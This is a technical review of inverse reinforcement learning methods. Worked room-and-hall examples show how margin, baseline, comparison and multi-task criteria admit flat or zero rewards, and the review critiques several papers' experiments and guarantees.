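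According to Skanda Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their paper, Ng and Russell describe the jump as a phase transition at some value λ₀. The reward is zero above λ₀ and bounded away from zero below it, and they recommend a λ just below λ₀.

The value of λ₀ depends on how one writes the gaps. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reproduces the matrix form of the program, which compares the expected values of the next states, (Pₐ\* − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ\*)⁻¹r, without the discount factor that multiplies them in a Q-function. Leaving out this factor makes every gap larger by a factor of 1/γ. In the two rooms, each gap becomes y − x, the objective becomes 2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|), and the threshold moves from 1 to 2. Nothing else changes, but a λ of 1.5 now gives a useful reward, whereas it gives the zero reward when the gaps include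 the discount factor.

Two rooms are too few to show what the penalty is good for. Add a room C, worth z, from which the expert also goes straight to B. The only alternative in C is to stay there, and leaving B still leads to A. The gaps are 0.5(y − x) in A, 0.5(y − x) in B and 0.5(y − z) in C, so their sum is 1.5y − x − 0.5z. A room keeps its reward only while its coefficient is larger than λ:

| λ | Room A | Room B | Room C |
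|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Just below the threshold, the program returns the reward most people would have guessed, which is 1 in the room the expert heads for and 0 everywhere else. In the second row, however, it gives A a lower reward than C, even though the expert leaves both rooms in the same way. This difference comes from the layout of the building rather than the expert's preferences. The door out of B leads to A, so A's reward counts in two gaps and C's in one.

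The shape of the bound has a similar effect. With no penalty and each room's reward limited to between −1 and 1, A and C are equally bad. If the sum of the squared rewards is limited instead, the best reward is proportional to the coefficients, so A is twice as bad as C. If the sum of the absolute rewards is limited, all of the reward goes to B.

### A large sum can hide a tie

The program maximises the sum of the gaps, so its solution can have a gap of zero in one place and a large gap in another. Suppose the building has an annex with rooms D and E. Some episodes start in D, and the expert goes from D to E and stays there. The annex door jams, so "move" works only half the time. The gap in each annex room is then (r(E) − r(D))/3, so the annex adds two thirds of r(E) − r(D) to the objective, while the main building adds y − x.

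For λ between 2/3 and 1, the program sets x = −1, y = 1 and both annex rewards to zero, so all behaviour within the annex is equally good. Since the program switches to the all-zero reward only at λ = 1, a user who follows the advice to stop just below that threshold gets the earlier reward, which is constant across half the building.

Maximising the smallest gap prevents this. With rewards between −1 and 1, the annex gap can be at most 2/3, which requires r(D) = −1 and r(E) = 1. The main building's gap is at least as large whenever y − x is at least 4/3. The drawback is that the objective depends only on the smallest gap, so it doesn't distinguish between values of x and y that meet this condition.

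*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar method. It requires every gap in the matrix form to be at least 1 and, among the rewards that satisfy this, looks for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The zero reward violates the constraint, so no penalty setting can make it the solution. The program has a solution only if some reward makes the expert strictly better than every alternative in every state, so it has none for the expert who goes back and forth between two rooms.

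Requiring a gap also protects against errors in the observer's model of the environment. Let β be the largest value such that some reward with total size one (the sum of its absolute values) has every gap at least β. Suppose each estimated coefficient of the gaps is off by at most ε. Scaling that reward up by 1/(β − ε) satisfies the estimated constraints, so the program's answer has total size at most 1/(β − ε). The answer's true gaps are therefore smaller than its estimated gaps by at most ε/(β − ε). Since the estimated gaps are at least 1, the true gaps are nonnegative if ε is at most β/2.

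The paper tested this on random problems with five states and five actions, and with seven of each, using thirty problems of each size and a discount factor of 0.1. The program received transition probabilities estimated from samples, and a trial counted as a success if the expert's policy was optimal under the resulting reward with the true probabilities. The new program succeeded in almost all trials once it had about as many samples as the theory requires. Ng and Russell's program succeeded much less often, as did three other methods in the seven-state problems. However, the required number of samples grows with 1/β², and β was about 0.0032 in these problems of at most seven states, which makes that factor roughly 100,000.

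The zero reward always passes this measure of success, so Ng and Russell's program would have scored 100% with a λ above the threshold, which returns the zero reward. The result is good evidence that requiring a gap keeps a reward feasible when the model is slightly wrong, but it doesn't show how informative the reward is.

### A convex program for practitioners

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) returned to Ng and Russell's program because most later methods solve non-convex problems by searching for a local optimum, so two runs on the same data can give different results. This is a nuisance in neuroscience, where researchers infer an animal's reward and then base further experiments on it. Ng and Russell's program is convex, so any local optimum is a global one. Zhu and colleagues rewrote it to fit in a few lines of CVXPY, a Python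 package that takes a convex problem in nearly mathematical notation and passes it to a solver.

They also prove a formula for a penalty at which the zero reward becomes optimal. The objective has a kink at r = 0, with a set of possible slope vectors. Each vector in the set has a largest entry in absolute value, and the critical λ is the smallest of these values. When every state has just one alternative action, there is only one slope vector, and its entries are the coefficients from the examples above (1.5 for the three rooms, or 3 in the matrix form). In practice they find the critical λ by bisection, lowering λ when the program returns an optimum of zero and raising it otherwise.

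Their first experiment used a 16-by-16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. The program received the optimal policy for the whole grid, with λ = 2 and R = 100, and took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one. (A λ of 2 would already make the zero reward optimal in the two rooms, so a good setting for one problem means little for the next.)

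When Zhu and colleagues then computed an optimal policy for the recovered reward, it matched the expert's action in 94% of the cells. The constraints make the expert's policy optimal under any reward the program returns, so the other 6%, about 15 cells, probably contain ties, or gaps too small for the solver to resolve, where the planner picked a different action. If so, maximising the sum of the gaps still left the expert's action with little or no advantage in several cells, as in the annex.

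The second experiment has an expert who changes goals. A "greedy snake" on a 48-by-48 grid chases a single rewarded cell, and when it gets there, the reward moves to another cell at random. The snake's choices contradict each other over the whole recording, so constant rewards may be the only feasible ones, and with any positive penalty the program returns zero. Zhu and colleagues cut the recording at each change of goal and solved one program per piece, with the constraints limited to the cells the snake visited in that piece. They treated any action that would have led out of those cells as bumping into a wall.

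The recording had 2,022 actions and 48 changes of goal. In every piece, the cell with the highest estimated reward was the true goal, and planning with the estimates reproduced 94% of the snake's actions. All the programs together took 432 milliseconds. The test was easy, though, because the researchers supplied the times at which the goal changed. Each piece ends when the snake reaches its goal, so the last cell of the piece is the goal.

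### The trap in comparing whole policies

A sum of gaps treats all states alike, including those the expert hardly ever visits. It may seem more natural to compare returns, and to pick the reward under which the expert's return exceeds that of every other policy by the most. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, suggests maximising the gap between the expert and the second-best policy, and writes the objective as

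max over r of min over π of [return of the expert − return of π],

with π ranging over all policies.

Taken literally, this objective gives a good reward the same score as a flat one. The minimum is taken over all policies, including the expert's own, whose margin over itself is zero, so it is never positive, and it is exactly zero for every feasible reward. In the two rooms, the three margins are 0, (y − x)/2 and (y − x)/6, so the smallest is 0 whenever y ≥ x, whether the rooms are worth −1 and 1 or both worth 0. Maximizing the objective therefore only separates feasible rewards from infeasible ones. With the penalty on large rewards that the lecture then suggests, the zero reward becomes the only maximizer.

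Leaving the expert's policy out of the minimum is only a partial fix. A randomised policy can deviate from the expert's arbitrarily rarely, which brings its margin arbitrarily close to zero. Restricting the comparison to deterministic policies works in the two rooms, where the runner-up goes back and forth and the margin (y − x)/6 is largest at x = −1, y = 1. But a deterministic policy that differs from the expert's only in a state the expert never reaches still has a margin of zero. Each deterministic policy also adds a constraint, and a 16-by-16 grid with five actions has 5²⁵⁶ such policies, a number with 179 digits.

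One way to avoid degenerate rewards is to credit policies for randomness, as the entropy methods do. The other ways change what the expert must outperform.

### A finite list of rivals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the expert only with policies their algorithm has already found. The shortest such list has a single entry, one baseline policy, but theirs grows. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w·φ(s), so a policy's return is w·μ, where μ holds the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects. Their algorithm starts from a random policy and repeats two steps:

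1. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the smallest margin of the expert over the listed policies is as large as possible.
2. Compute the optimal policy for those weights and add it to the list.

It stops when the margin in the first step is at most some tolerance ε.

In the two-room example, suppose the features indicate which room the agent is in and the first policy is to stay in A. With normalised returns, the expert's feature totals are (½, ½) and the first policy's are (1, 0). The weights that maximise the margin point in the direction of the expert's totals minus the first policy's, so w is about (−0.71, 0.71) and the margin is 0.71. The optimal policy for this reward is to move to B and stay, which is what the expert does. The algorithm adds this policy to its list and stops in the next round because the largest possible margin is then zero.

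On that last round, the expert's behaviour is on the list, so any feasible weights achieve the margin of zero, including w = (0, 0). Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version in which the weights are the difference between the expert's feature totals and those of the nearest mixture found so far. These weights shrink towards zero as the algorithm converges. A user who wants an informative reward would have to take one from an earlier round and explain why they chose that round.

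Despite this, the method serves its own purpose, which is to return policies. If two policies have nearly the same feature totals, they have nearly the same return under every reward the features can express, so it doesn't matter which of those rewards is true. Abbeel and Ng prove that with k features, the algorithm stops after on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. For any true weights whose absolute values add up to at most one, some policy on the list, or a mixture of the listed policies, comes within ε of the expert's return. They also state that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

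Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, confirmed this in practice. They gave the algorithm one feature per cell on a 16-by-16 grid, so that the weights were the reward itself. The weights varied a good deal from run to run because of the random first policy, and they called the result unreliable. (The paper dates from 2011, when a conference rejected it, and Castro posted it later without revision, with the warning that he would not submit it in that form.)

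Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories also uses a growing list of policies, but it adds up the margins instead of taking the smallest, and it counts negative margins double. A policy that copies the expert adds zero to the sum, so it doesn't affect which reward is chosen.

### A margin that grows with the difference

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) keeps all policies in the comparison but requires a smaller margin over those that resemble the expert. A loss function L(π) measures how far a policy departs from the demonstration, for instance by how often it takes a different action. The expert's expected reward must exceed that of every policy π by at least L(π). This loss is zero for the expert's own policy, so the expert meets the requirement when compared with itself. The method chooses the weights with the smallest squared norm that satisfy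 these constraints, using a slack variable to allow violations, which are penalised.

Let a policy's loss be the discounted share of steps on which it takes an action the expert would not have taken. The expert's margin over π is Σ d(s,a) g(s,a), where d(s,a) is the discounted share of steps on which π takes action a in state s, and g(s,a) is the action gap. The loss is the same sum with g replaced by 1 for each action the expert would not take. The margin is therefore at least as large as the loss for every policy if each of those actions has a gap of at least 1. If the expert reaches every state, this condition is also necessary. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* places much the same constraint on each action.

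For the two rooms, staying in A has a loss of 1 and a margin of (y − x)/2, and going back and forth has a loss of 1/3 and a margin of (y − x)/6. Each margin must be at least as large as its loss, which in both cases means y − x ≥ 2. The smallest reward that satisfies this is x = −1, y = 1, this time without any bound on the reward.

The squared length also behaves better than Ng and Russell's penalty. Suppose the method minimises ½(x² + y²) plus c times the slack. The solution is x = −c/2, y = c/2 for c up to 2, and x = −1, y = 1 for larger c. Lowering c below 2 shrinks the reward without changing its direction, and the reward reaches zero only at c = 0, not at some positive threshold.

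Ratliff and colleagues designed their method to learn a reward that can be applied to new maps. They tested it on route planning for outdoor robots. From one example path on a satellite image, the method learned costs for different kinds of terrain, which a planner then used to find routes in a region outside the training data. An example path that kept to the road produced routes along roads, and another that kept to the trees produced routes under cover. With laser data from a helicopter, the learned routes often matched the demonstrator's in held-out regions. Where they differed, they still followed roads and avoided buildings and grass.

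For comparison, Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the demonstrator's next step. It was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its complete routes were poor. A regression trained on terrain that a person had labelled by hand as low or high cost also did worse than the margin method, even though that person had seen the method's cost maps. These results support the claim that the rewards can be used elsewhere. The evidence is mostly pictures of routes and closeness to a demonstrated path, so it doesn't show that the costs are those the demonstrator had in mind. The researchers don't claim that they are. They say they aim to mimic behaviour, and they are agnostic about whether a true reward exists.

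### How sharply the return falls

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers only policies close to the expert's. It represents the expert by a policy with adjustable parameters. If the expert is optimal, a tiny change to the parameters should have no first-order effect on the return, just as the ground is level at the top of a hill. Among the rewards that meet this condition, the method selects one under which the return curves downwards most sharply.

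To see this in the two rooms, suppose that an agent deviates from the expert's action with probability θ² at every step, and that the expert has θ = 0. Both rooms have the same gap and the agent spends a share θ² of its time deviating, so its normalised return is

(x + y)/2 − θ²(y − x)/2.

The slope at θ = 0 is zero for every reward, including those with x > y, which have a minimum there, so the slope alone is not enough. The curvature is −(y − x), which is zero for flat rewards and most negative at x = −1, y = 1. The margin over nearby policies still goes to zero as they approach the expert, but the curvature measures how fast it grows as they move away. It doesn't measure the margin over distant policies, which can matter if the parameters allow for more than one peak.

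### Why should the true reward have a large margin?

Nothing in the expert's behaviour suggests that the true reward favours the expert by the largest margin, since the move to B doesn't show how much better B is. Assuming so does no harm in the plain two-room example, because any two rewards with y > x differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, so they rank all policies the same way.

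The largest-margin reward exaggerates the difference between the rooms, which matters once the reward is combined with something on a fixed scale. Suppose the rooms are really worth 0.4 and 0.5, and the door between them has a toll of 0.3. Staying in A is worth 0.8 in total, while moving to B is worth 0.9 less the toll, or 0.6, so the expert would now stay. A planner that subtracts the toll from the largest-margin reward gets −2 for staying and −0.3 for moving, so it moves to B.

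Large margins can also hide differences among the options the expert rejects. Castro and colleagues prove this with a single choice between three actions. A reward of 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for the other two makes the expert optimal but the rejected actions equally bad, even though their true rewards may differ by any amount. In Castro and colleagues' grid, even rows were better than odd ones, but this could not be seen from the optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produced a policy that did not distinguish between them, and Castro and colleagues report similar results for maximum margin planning.

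The usual reply is that the criterion was meant only to pick a reward from the feasible set that a planner can work with, not to find the true one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls its criteria "natural heuristics", and The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell allowed for other useful ones. The reply is convincing for planning in the original environment. If a planner's estimates of Q-values are each off by less than e, it still chooses the expert's action wherever the gap is at least 2e. The gaps should therefore be large everywhere relative to the planner's error, which favours maximising the smallest gap rather than the sum of the gaps.

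A large margin is a poor reason to use a reward in another environment, and a larger one can even do harm there. If the reward in the two rooms also depends on the action, an extension that Zhu and colleagues call straightforward, the sum of the gaps is twice the reward for staying in B, minus the reward for staying in A, minus the reward for leaving B. With a small penalty, the program assigns 1 to staying in B, −1 to each deviation and 0 to moving out of A. The gaps then add up to 4, compared with 2 for the best reward that depends only on the room.

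In the second building, where the actions are swapped, moving from A to B loses 1 under this reward, and B can return at most 0.5 after discounting, so the planner stays in A permanently. The reward with x = −1 and y = 1, which has half the margin, sends it to B. Restricting the reward to one number per room is what helped, and the robots in Ratliff and colleagues' experiments probably benefited from a similar restriction, since their costs depended on the terrain and not on which way the demonstrator had turned.

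## What does comparing the expert with a worse policy add?

Measuring the expert's margin over all other policies causes problems because some of those policies copy the expert or nearly do. The observer can avoid this by using a single baseline policy that they know or assume to be worse than the expert, and selecting the reward under which the expert beats it by the most. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built this criterion into a linear program that works from recordings alone, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*. They also proposed having people compare recordings as a second remedy for flat rewards.

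### Estimating the feasible set from recordings

The observer has n recordings of the expert, each H steps long, but doesn't know the expert's policy or where actions lead, and estimates both by counting. The estimated share of a state-action pair is its average discounted count per recording, multiplied by 1 − γ. To estimate the effects of actions, the observer counts which states came next.

A reward r belongs to the estimated set if some function V of the state meets three conditions:

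1. V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] ≥ r(s,a) for every state and action (primal feasibility).
2. (1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) − Σ dₑ(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_g (a small duality gap).
3. −1 ≤ r(s,a) ≤ 1 (a bounded reward).

Here dₑ is the expert's estimated occupancy measure. The first two conditions are the optimality conditions from the linear program's dual, with a tolerance added. The first makes (1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) V(s) an upper bound on every policy's normalised return, and the second requires the expert to come within ε_g of that bound. Together they guarantee that the expert's suboptimality is at most ε_g, without computing an optimal policy for each candidate reward.

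All three conditions are linear in r and V, so the set is a polyhedron and a solver can maximise any linear expression over it. With real data, the expert's estimated shares may not exactly satisfy the estimated flow equations. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore loosen these equations, which adds a penalty on large values of V to the second condition.

Setting r and V to zero satisfies every condition, whatever the data and however small ε_g is. The set is therefore never empty, and a user can lower ε_g to zero without the program failing. For the same reason, the program doesn't fail when the recordings come from an expert who is far from optimal, so the user gets no warning. The set shrinks toward flat rewards instead, and Kim, Zhang and colleagues caution that too small an ε_g can leave only trivial or degenerate solutions.

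Equality in the first condition means that an action has a gap of zero, which can create a tie if the expert avoids that action. The three conditions allow such equalities, so the program needs an objective to steer the solver away from them.

### Maximising the lead over a baseline

Let b be the occupancy measure of the baseline policy. The program then chooses the reward in the estimated set that maximises

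Σ r(s,a) (dₑ(s,a) − b(s,a)),

which is the expert's normalised return minus the baseline's. Kim, Zhang and colleagues suggest a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, since it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are equally good. A small number of recordings of this policy is enough to estimate b.

In the two rooms, the expert spends half its discounted time in each. The random policy is in A at the first step and in either room with equal probability after that, so its share of time in A is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75, and its share in B is 0.25. The expert's lead is

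(0.5x + 0.5y) − (0.75x + 0.25y) = 0.25(y − x),

which is largest at x = −1, y = 1.

A flat reward gives the expert a lead of zero over any baseline, so it can be a solution only if no reward in the set puts the expert ahead of the baseline. If the maximum lead is zero, the baseline, the data or the form of the reward has to change.

When the expert is exactly optimal, its lead over the baseline is the weighted sum of the action gaps, Σ b(s,a) g(s,a). The choice of baseline therefore determines how much each gap counts, whereas Ng and Russell's program counts every state once.

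### What a single baseline misses

Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the expert always takes the first. The rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ each lie between −1 and 1, and the expert is optimal if r₁ is at least as large as the other two. If the baseline always takes the third action, the expert's lead is r₁ − r₃. This is largest, at 2, when r₁ = 1 and r₃ = −1, whatever the value of r₂. The second action can therefore be as good as the expert's, with r₂ = 1. If the baseline instead chooses uniformly at random, the lead is (2r₁ − r₂ − r₃)/3. This is largest only when r₁ = 1 and r₂ = r₃ = −1, which makes the expert's action strictly better than both others.

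A random baseline does not always break ties, though. Suppose a hall lies between rooms A and B. "Move" takes the agent from A to the hall and from the hall to B, where it stays whatever action it takes. The expert always moves, and the reward depends only on the agent's location.

| | Room A | Hall | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's share of time | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Random policy's share of time | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
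| Difference | −1/6 | 1/36 | 5/36 |

The expert's lead is largest under a reward of −1 in A and 1 in both the hall and B. The expert is optimal under this reward, but so is an agent that stops in the hall. No other reward gives as large a lead, so this time the tie doesn't come from the solver choosing badly among several solutions.

The hall gets a high reward because the random policy spends much of its time in A. Raising the hall's reward by one unit makes leaving A more attractive, which adds 1/4 to the gap for staying in A. It also subtracts 1/2 from the gap for staying in the hall. But the random policy stays in A three times as often as in the hall, so the weighted sum of the gaps goes up.

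A positive lead over one baseline therefore shows only that the expert beats that baseline. A linear program has a solution at a corner of its feasible set, and at some corners an action gap is zero. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use the same criterion for several imperfect demonstrators and note that it may have more than one solution.

One way to fix this is to add the unwanted policy as a second baseline and maximise the smaller of the expert's leads over the two baselines. Abbeel and Ng similarly compare the expert with a growing list of policies. If the second baseline stops in the hall, the best rewards are −1 in A, −0.2 in the hall and 1 in B. Both leads are then 0.3, which breaks the tie.

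Recorded failures can also serve as the worse behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues that looks for a policy whose average features match those of successful demonstrations and differ from those of failed ones. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies a related idea to language models, requiring a larger margin on pairs that count as failures than on other pairs. The larger margin can only shrink the set of rewards that meet the requirement. Measures of ambiguity such as the set's diameter need not fall as a result, although the paper concludes that they must. For example, cutting one corner off a square leaves the other diagonal, and so the diameter, unchanged.

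### Actions the expert never takes

Kim, Zhang and colleagues multiply the first condition by the expert's estimated share of each state-action pair, which lets them work directly with counts. For a pair that the expert never visits, both sides become zero, so the condition rules nothing out, and their method gives the pair a reward of zero. The method uses the random policy's recordings only to estimate b, although those recordings would also show where the missing actions lead.

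Suppose the reward in the two rooms may depend on the action. The expert never stays in A or leaves B, so both actions get a reward of zero. Moving out of A gets a reward p, and staying in B gets a reward q. If we ignore the penalty for large V, all values of p and q from −1 to 1 satisfy the three conditions, including p = q = −1. Under that reward, the expert's normalised return is −1, while an agent that stays in A gets 0.

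Here the selection step lets the method find a reward that makes the expert optimal. The expert's lead over the random policy is 0.125p + 0.375q, so the program returns p = q = 1. But this reward only encodes the expert's policy, so a planner that uses it in the second building stays in A. With one number per room, the same program returns x = −1, y = 1, and the planner goes to B.

### A guarantee that the zero reward also meets

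Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, no rival policy beats the expert by more than ε under a reward from the estimated set, where

ε = ε_g + (1 + B)γᴴ + (1 − γᴴ)√(2 log(1/δ)/n) + B(1 − γᴴ)√(2m log(2/δ)/n)

and m is the number of state-action pairs. The theorem covers rivals whose share of any pair is at most B times the expert's. The second term comes from cutting the recordings off after H steps, and the last two come from having only n of them.

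The zero reward meets this guarantee perfectly, because the theorem only limits how much worse the expert can do than other policies. Only the selection step deals with flat rewards.

The theorem's guarantee also covers fewer rivals than its wording suggests. It holds for those that use only state-action pairs the expert uses. The proof describes each rival by the ratio of its shares to the expert's, and this ratio is undefined for actions the expert never takes. The guarantee can fail for rivals that take such actions. For example, the reward p = q = −1 meets the theorem's conditions, but staying in A beats the expert by 1.

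For short recordings, the bound can be too loose to be informative. In their experiments, Kim, Zhang and colleagues used B = 100, a discount factor of 0.95 and 20 steps, so the second term alone is about 36, however many recordings there are. With rewards between −1 and 1, two normalised returns can differ by at most 2. Reducing the second term below 0.1 would require recordings of 135 steps.

### Asking people to compare recordings

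The other remedy adds a second kind of evidence, a person's choice of the better of two recordings. Under a given reward, the error of a choice is the discounted return of the rejected recording minus that of the chosen one, and no error may exceed a slack ε_r. These conditions are also linear, so the program can include them alongside the three conditions from the expert's recordings.

Suppose one three-step recording in the two rooms goes from A to B and stays there, while another stays in A. Their returns differ by 0.75(y − x). If a person picks the first recording and the slack is zero, the condition is y ≥ x, which already followed from the expert's behaviour, so all constant rewards still pass. If the chosen recording's return must instead be higher by at least δ = 0.3, the condition becomes y − x ≥ 0.4, which excludes every constant reward, including zero.

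Disguised flat rewards are harder to exclude this way. Under a reward that consists only of a value part, a recording of H steps has a return of V(start) − γᴴ V(end), because it stops before discounting has removed the last term. Take V(A) = 0 and V(B) = −1. Moving out of A then gives a reward of 0.5 and each step of staying in B gives −0.5, so the first recording has a return of 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 and the second a return of 0. This reward ranks the recordings correctly and passes for any δ up to 0.125, although all policies have the same return under it in the long run. Longer recordings make the last term smaller, but γᴴ is still 0.36 after 20 steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

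When people disagree about which of two recordings is better, their answers can push a method that minimises the error towards the zero reward. If the method minimises the largest error, one dissenter among a hundred people is enough to make it give both recordings the same reward. If it minimises the average error, it gives the higher reward to the recording most people preferred, but it learns nothing from an even split.

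The slack that Kim, Zhang and colleagues allow avoids this, but combined with a strict preference it can make the zero reward acceptable again. If two people disagree about a pair of recordings whose returns differ by Δ, their answers require both Δ ≥ δ − ε_r and −Δ ≥ δ − ε_r. Adding these shows that ε_r must be at least δ. If every answer uses the same δ, one such disagreement therefore forces enough slack for the zero reward to satisfy all the constraints.

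Answers are less fragile when they also express how strong the preference is. In the continuous version, people give a number between −1 and 1, and the chosen recording must score higher than the other by a margin proportional to the number's absolute value. A weak disagreement about one pair then needs only a little slack, and a strong preference about another pair can still exclude the zero reward.

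Kim, Zhang and colleagues also bound how often a reward that fits all the collected answers will fail on a new one. With 1,000 answers, the bound is about 4% at 95% confidence. The proof treats the reward as fixed before the answers are collected, but the method chooses it afterwards, so the bound is probably optimistic when there are many state-action pairs. The zero reward also never fails on a new answer if the slack is positive, because its error is always zero.

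Kim, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which comparisons work better without a model of how people choose. People consistently prefer option 3 to option 2 and option 2 to option 1, but the survey asks about options 1 and 2 more than 40 times as often as about options 2 and 3, and never about 1 and 3. A maximum likelihood method looks for the reward that makes the answers most probable. In this example, it assumes that people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. Because the size of the reward is limited, the method mainly fits the frequent answers and ranks option 2 first. In the linear program, an answer imposes the same condition however often it occurs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues state that the program finds option 3 whenever ε_r is zero or negative. However, when ε_r is exactly zero, a reward of zero everywhere still satisfies the conditions,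 so the result requires a negative ε_r, which amounts to a strict preference.

### How the methods performed

Kim, Zhang and colleagues tested the program on random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, drawing new transition probabilities and a new starting distribution for each run. In every state, the true reward was 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. The expert took the better action only 52% of the time. Each recording lasted 20 steps, and they did 200 runs for each sample size.

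They computed an optimal policy under the estimated reward and another under the true reward, and added up the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. This error is 0 if the policies behave identically and can be at most 2. Four versions of the program competed with a maximum likelihood method by Zeng and colleagues, which alternates between adjusting the reward and solving for the policy it implies:

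| Version | ε_g | What it used besides the expert's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, looser | 0.01/√n | Recordings of the random policy |
| Baseline, tighter | 0.001/√n | Recordings of the random policy |
| Discrete comparisons | 0.01/√n | Which of two random recordings is better |
| Continuous comparisons | 0.1/√n | Which is better, and how strongly |

In each version, a third of the recordings came from the random policy. The linear programs generally had lower errors than the maximum likelihood method. Results improved with the tighter ε_g and with added comparisons, and continuous answers helped more than discrete ones.

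Kim, Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of continuous answers to the stricter constraints they allow. But the continuous version also had an ε_g ten times as large, and its simulated evaluators always favoured the recording with the higher true return. The discrete evaluators chose at random, with a probability that depended on the difference in return. Two random recordings in this problem differ in return by only about 0.17 on average, so these evaluators picked the better one about 54% of the time. The advantage of continuous answers may therefore come from their accuracy rather than the stricter constraints.

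A separate test used only comparisons. Evaluators always picked the better recording, which had to win by at least 0.01. As the number of answers grew, the program's error fell quickly, while the error of a cautious maximum likelihood method fell slowly. Strict preferences evidently work when the answers are consistent. However, the test suited the maximum likelihood method badly because that method assumed evaluators sometimes err.

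The effect of ε_g is harder to interpret. Under the true reward, the best normalised return is 1 and the expert's is 0.952, so the expert's suboptimality is 0.048. Both baseline versions allow at most 0.01, so the true reward would fail the test if the occupancy measures were exact. The rewards that pass would all be nearly flat, because the action gaps, weighted by the expert's behaviour, could add up to no more than ε_g. The recordings stop after 20 steps, which makes the conditions less exact, so the rewards in the experiment may have had larger gaps. The error measure doesn't show whether they did, because it depends only on which policy is optimal, so a reward of 0.001 for the better action and 0 for the other would score as well as the true one.

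The problem is also easier than it looks, because the best action is the same in every state. An observer could ignore the states and pick whichever action the expert takes more often. With 100 recordings, or 2,000 actions, this rule would find the best policy about 96% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the criterion can recover a reward that requires the expert to plan ahead, for example by walking through a room it dislikes to reach one it likes. Kim, Zhang and colleagues leave for future work whether their rewards transfer to similar environments. This problem couldn't have tested that, because the first action would remain the best one wherever the actions led.

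## Can more demonstrators or more environments remove flat rewards?

Under the zero reward, every policy has a return of zero in every environment. If a demonstrator is optimal, the reward must give their policy a return at least as high as any other policy's, which the zero reward does because all returns are equal. If a demonstrator is at most ε worse than the best policy, the difference in return must not exceed ε, and under the zero reward that difference is always zero. The zero reward, like every other constant reward, therefore satisfies all such conditions, no matter how many demonstrators and environments they come from.

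To exclude these rewards, a condition has to demand a difference of some minimum size. In the two rooms, suppose the observer already knows that y ≥ x and then learns one more fact:

| Extra information | Condition | Does zero pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The expert also goes to B in another building | y − x ≥ 0 | Yes |
| A novice who stays in A is at most 0.5 worse than the expert | y − x ≤ 1 | Yes |
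| That novice is at least 0.2 worse | y − x ≥ 0.4 | No |
| The expert still goes to B when each step there costs a known 0.25 | y − x ≥ 0.25 | No |

### What a second environment removes

More environments remove some flat rewards, namely those that look informative but are not. Suppose the reward can depend on the action as well as the room, and consider rewards that consist only of the value part, with V(A) = a and V(B) = b. These rewards are flat in the first building. Now suppose the observer also watches the expert in the second building, where "stay" and "move" have swapped effects, and the expert again goes to B and remains there. Under these rewards, that behaviour is optimal in the second building exactly when b ≥ a.

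The second demonstration therefore rules out every reward in this family that would send a planner to A. The rewards with b > a survive, but they are no longer flat because they favour B in the second building. Only the constant rewards, with a = b, are flat in both buildings. The observer now knows that the expert prefers B if it prefers either room, but still cannot tell whether it has a preference.

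### A known price for each choice

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) overcomes this obstacle by adding a reward that the observer knows. A person has an unknown reward θ for each state, which stays the same across tasks. Each task has its own environment and known reward R, and the person acts optimally for θ + R. In the paper's example, θ includes a reward for courtesy on the road, and R is a reward for completing a parking manoeuvre.

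If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by bisection. One state is a reference with a reward of zero. In every other state, one action keeps the person there and another moves them to the reference state, where they remain. The person stays in a state s only if θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and leaves only if it is at most zero, so each demonstration compares θ(s) with −R(s), which the learner chose.

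Suppose room A is the reference, so x = 0, the true value of y is 0.3, and the person starts in B. With R(B) = 0 the person stays, so y ≥ 0. With R(B) = −0.5 the person leaves, so y ≤ 0.5. With R(B) = −0.25 the person stays, so y ≥ 0.25. This third demonstration excludes the zero reward, because somebody indifferent between the rooms would not have accepted a penalty of 0.25 per step to stay in B. After seven tasks, the midpoint of the remaining interval is within 0.01 of y. The same tasks work for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of ε grows as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

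A constant added to θ remains unidentifiable. Amin and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks exactly when they differ by a constant, so this ambiguity does not affect behaviour. The scale of θ can never be identified from ordinary demonstrations, but it can be measured here because R has a known scale.

They also mention a version in which R is always zero and only the environment changes. By the argument at the start of this section, no demonstration in that version can rule out a constant reward, so the observer has to assume beforehand that the person's reward is not constant.

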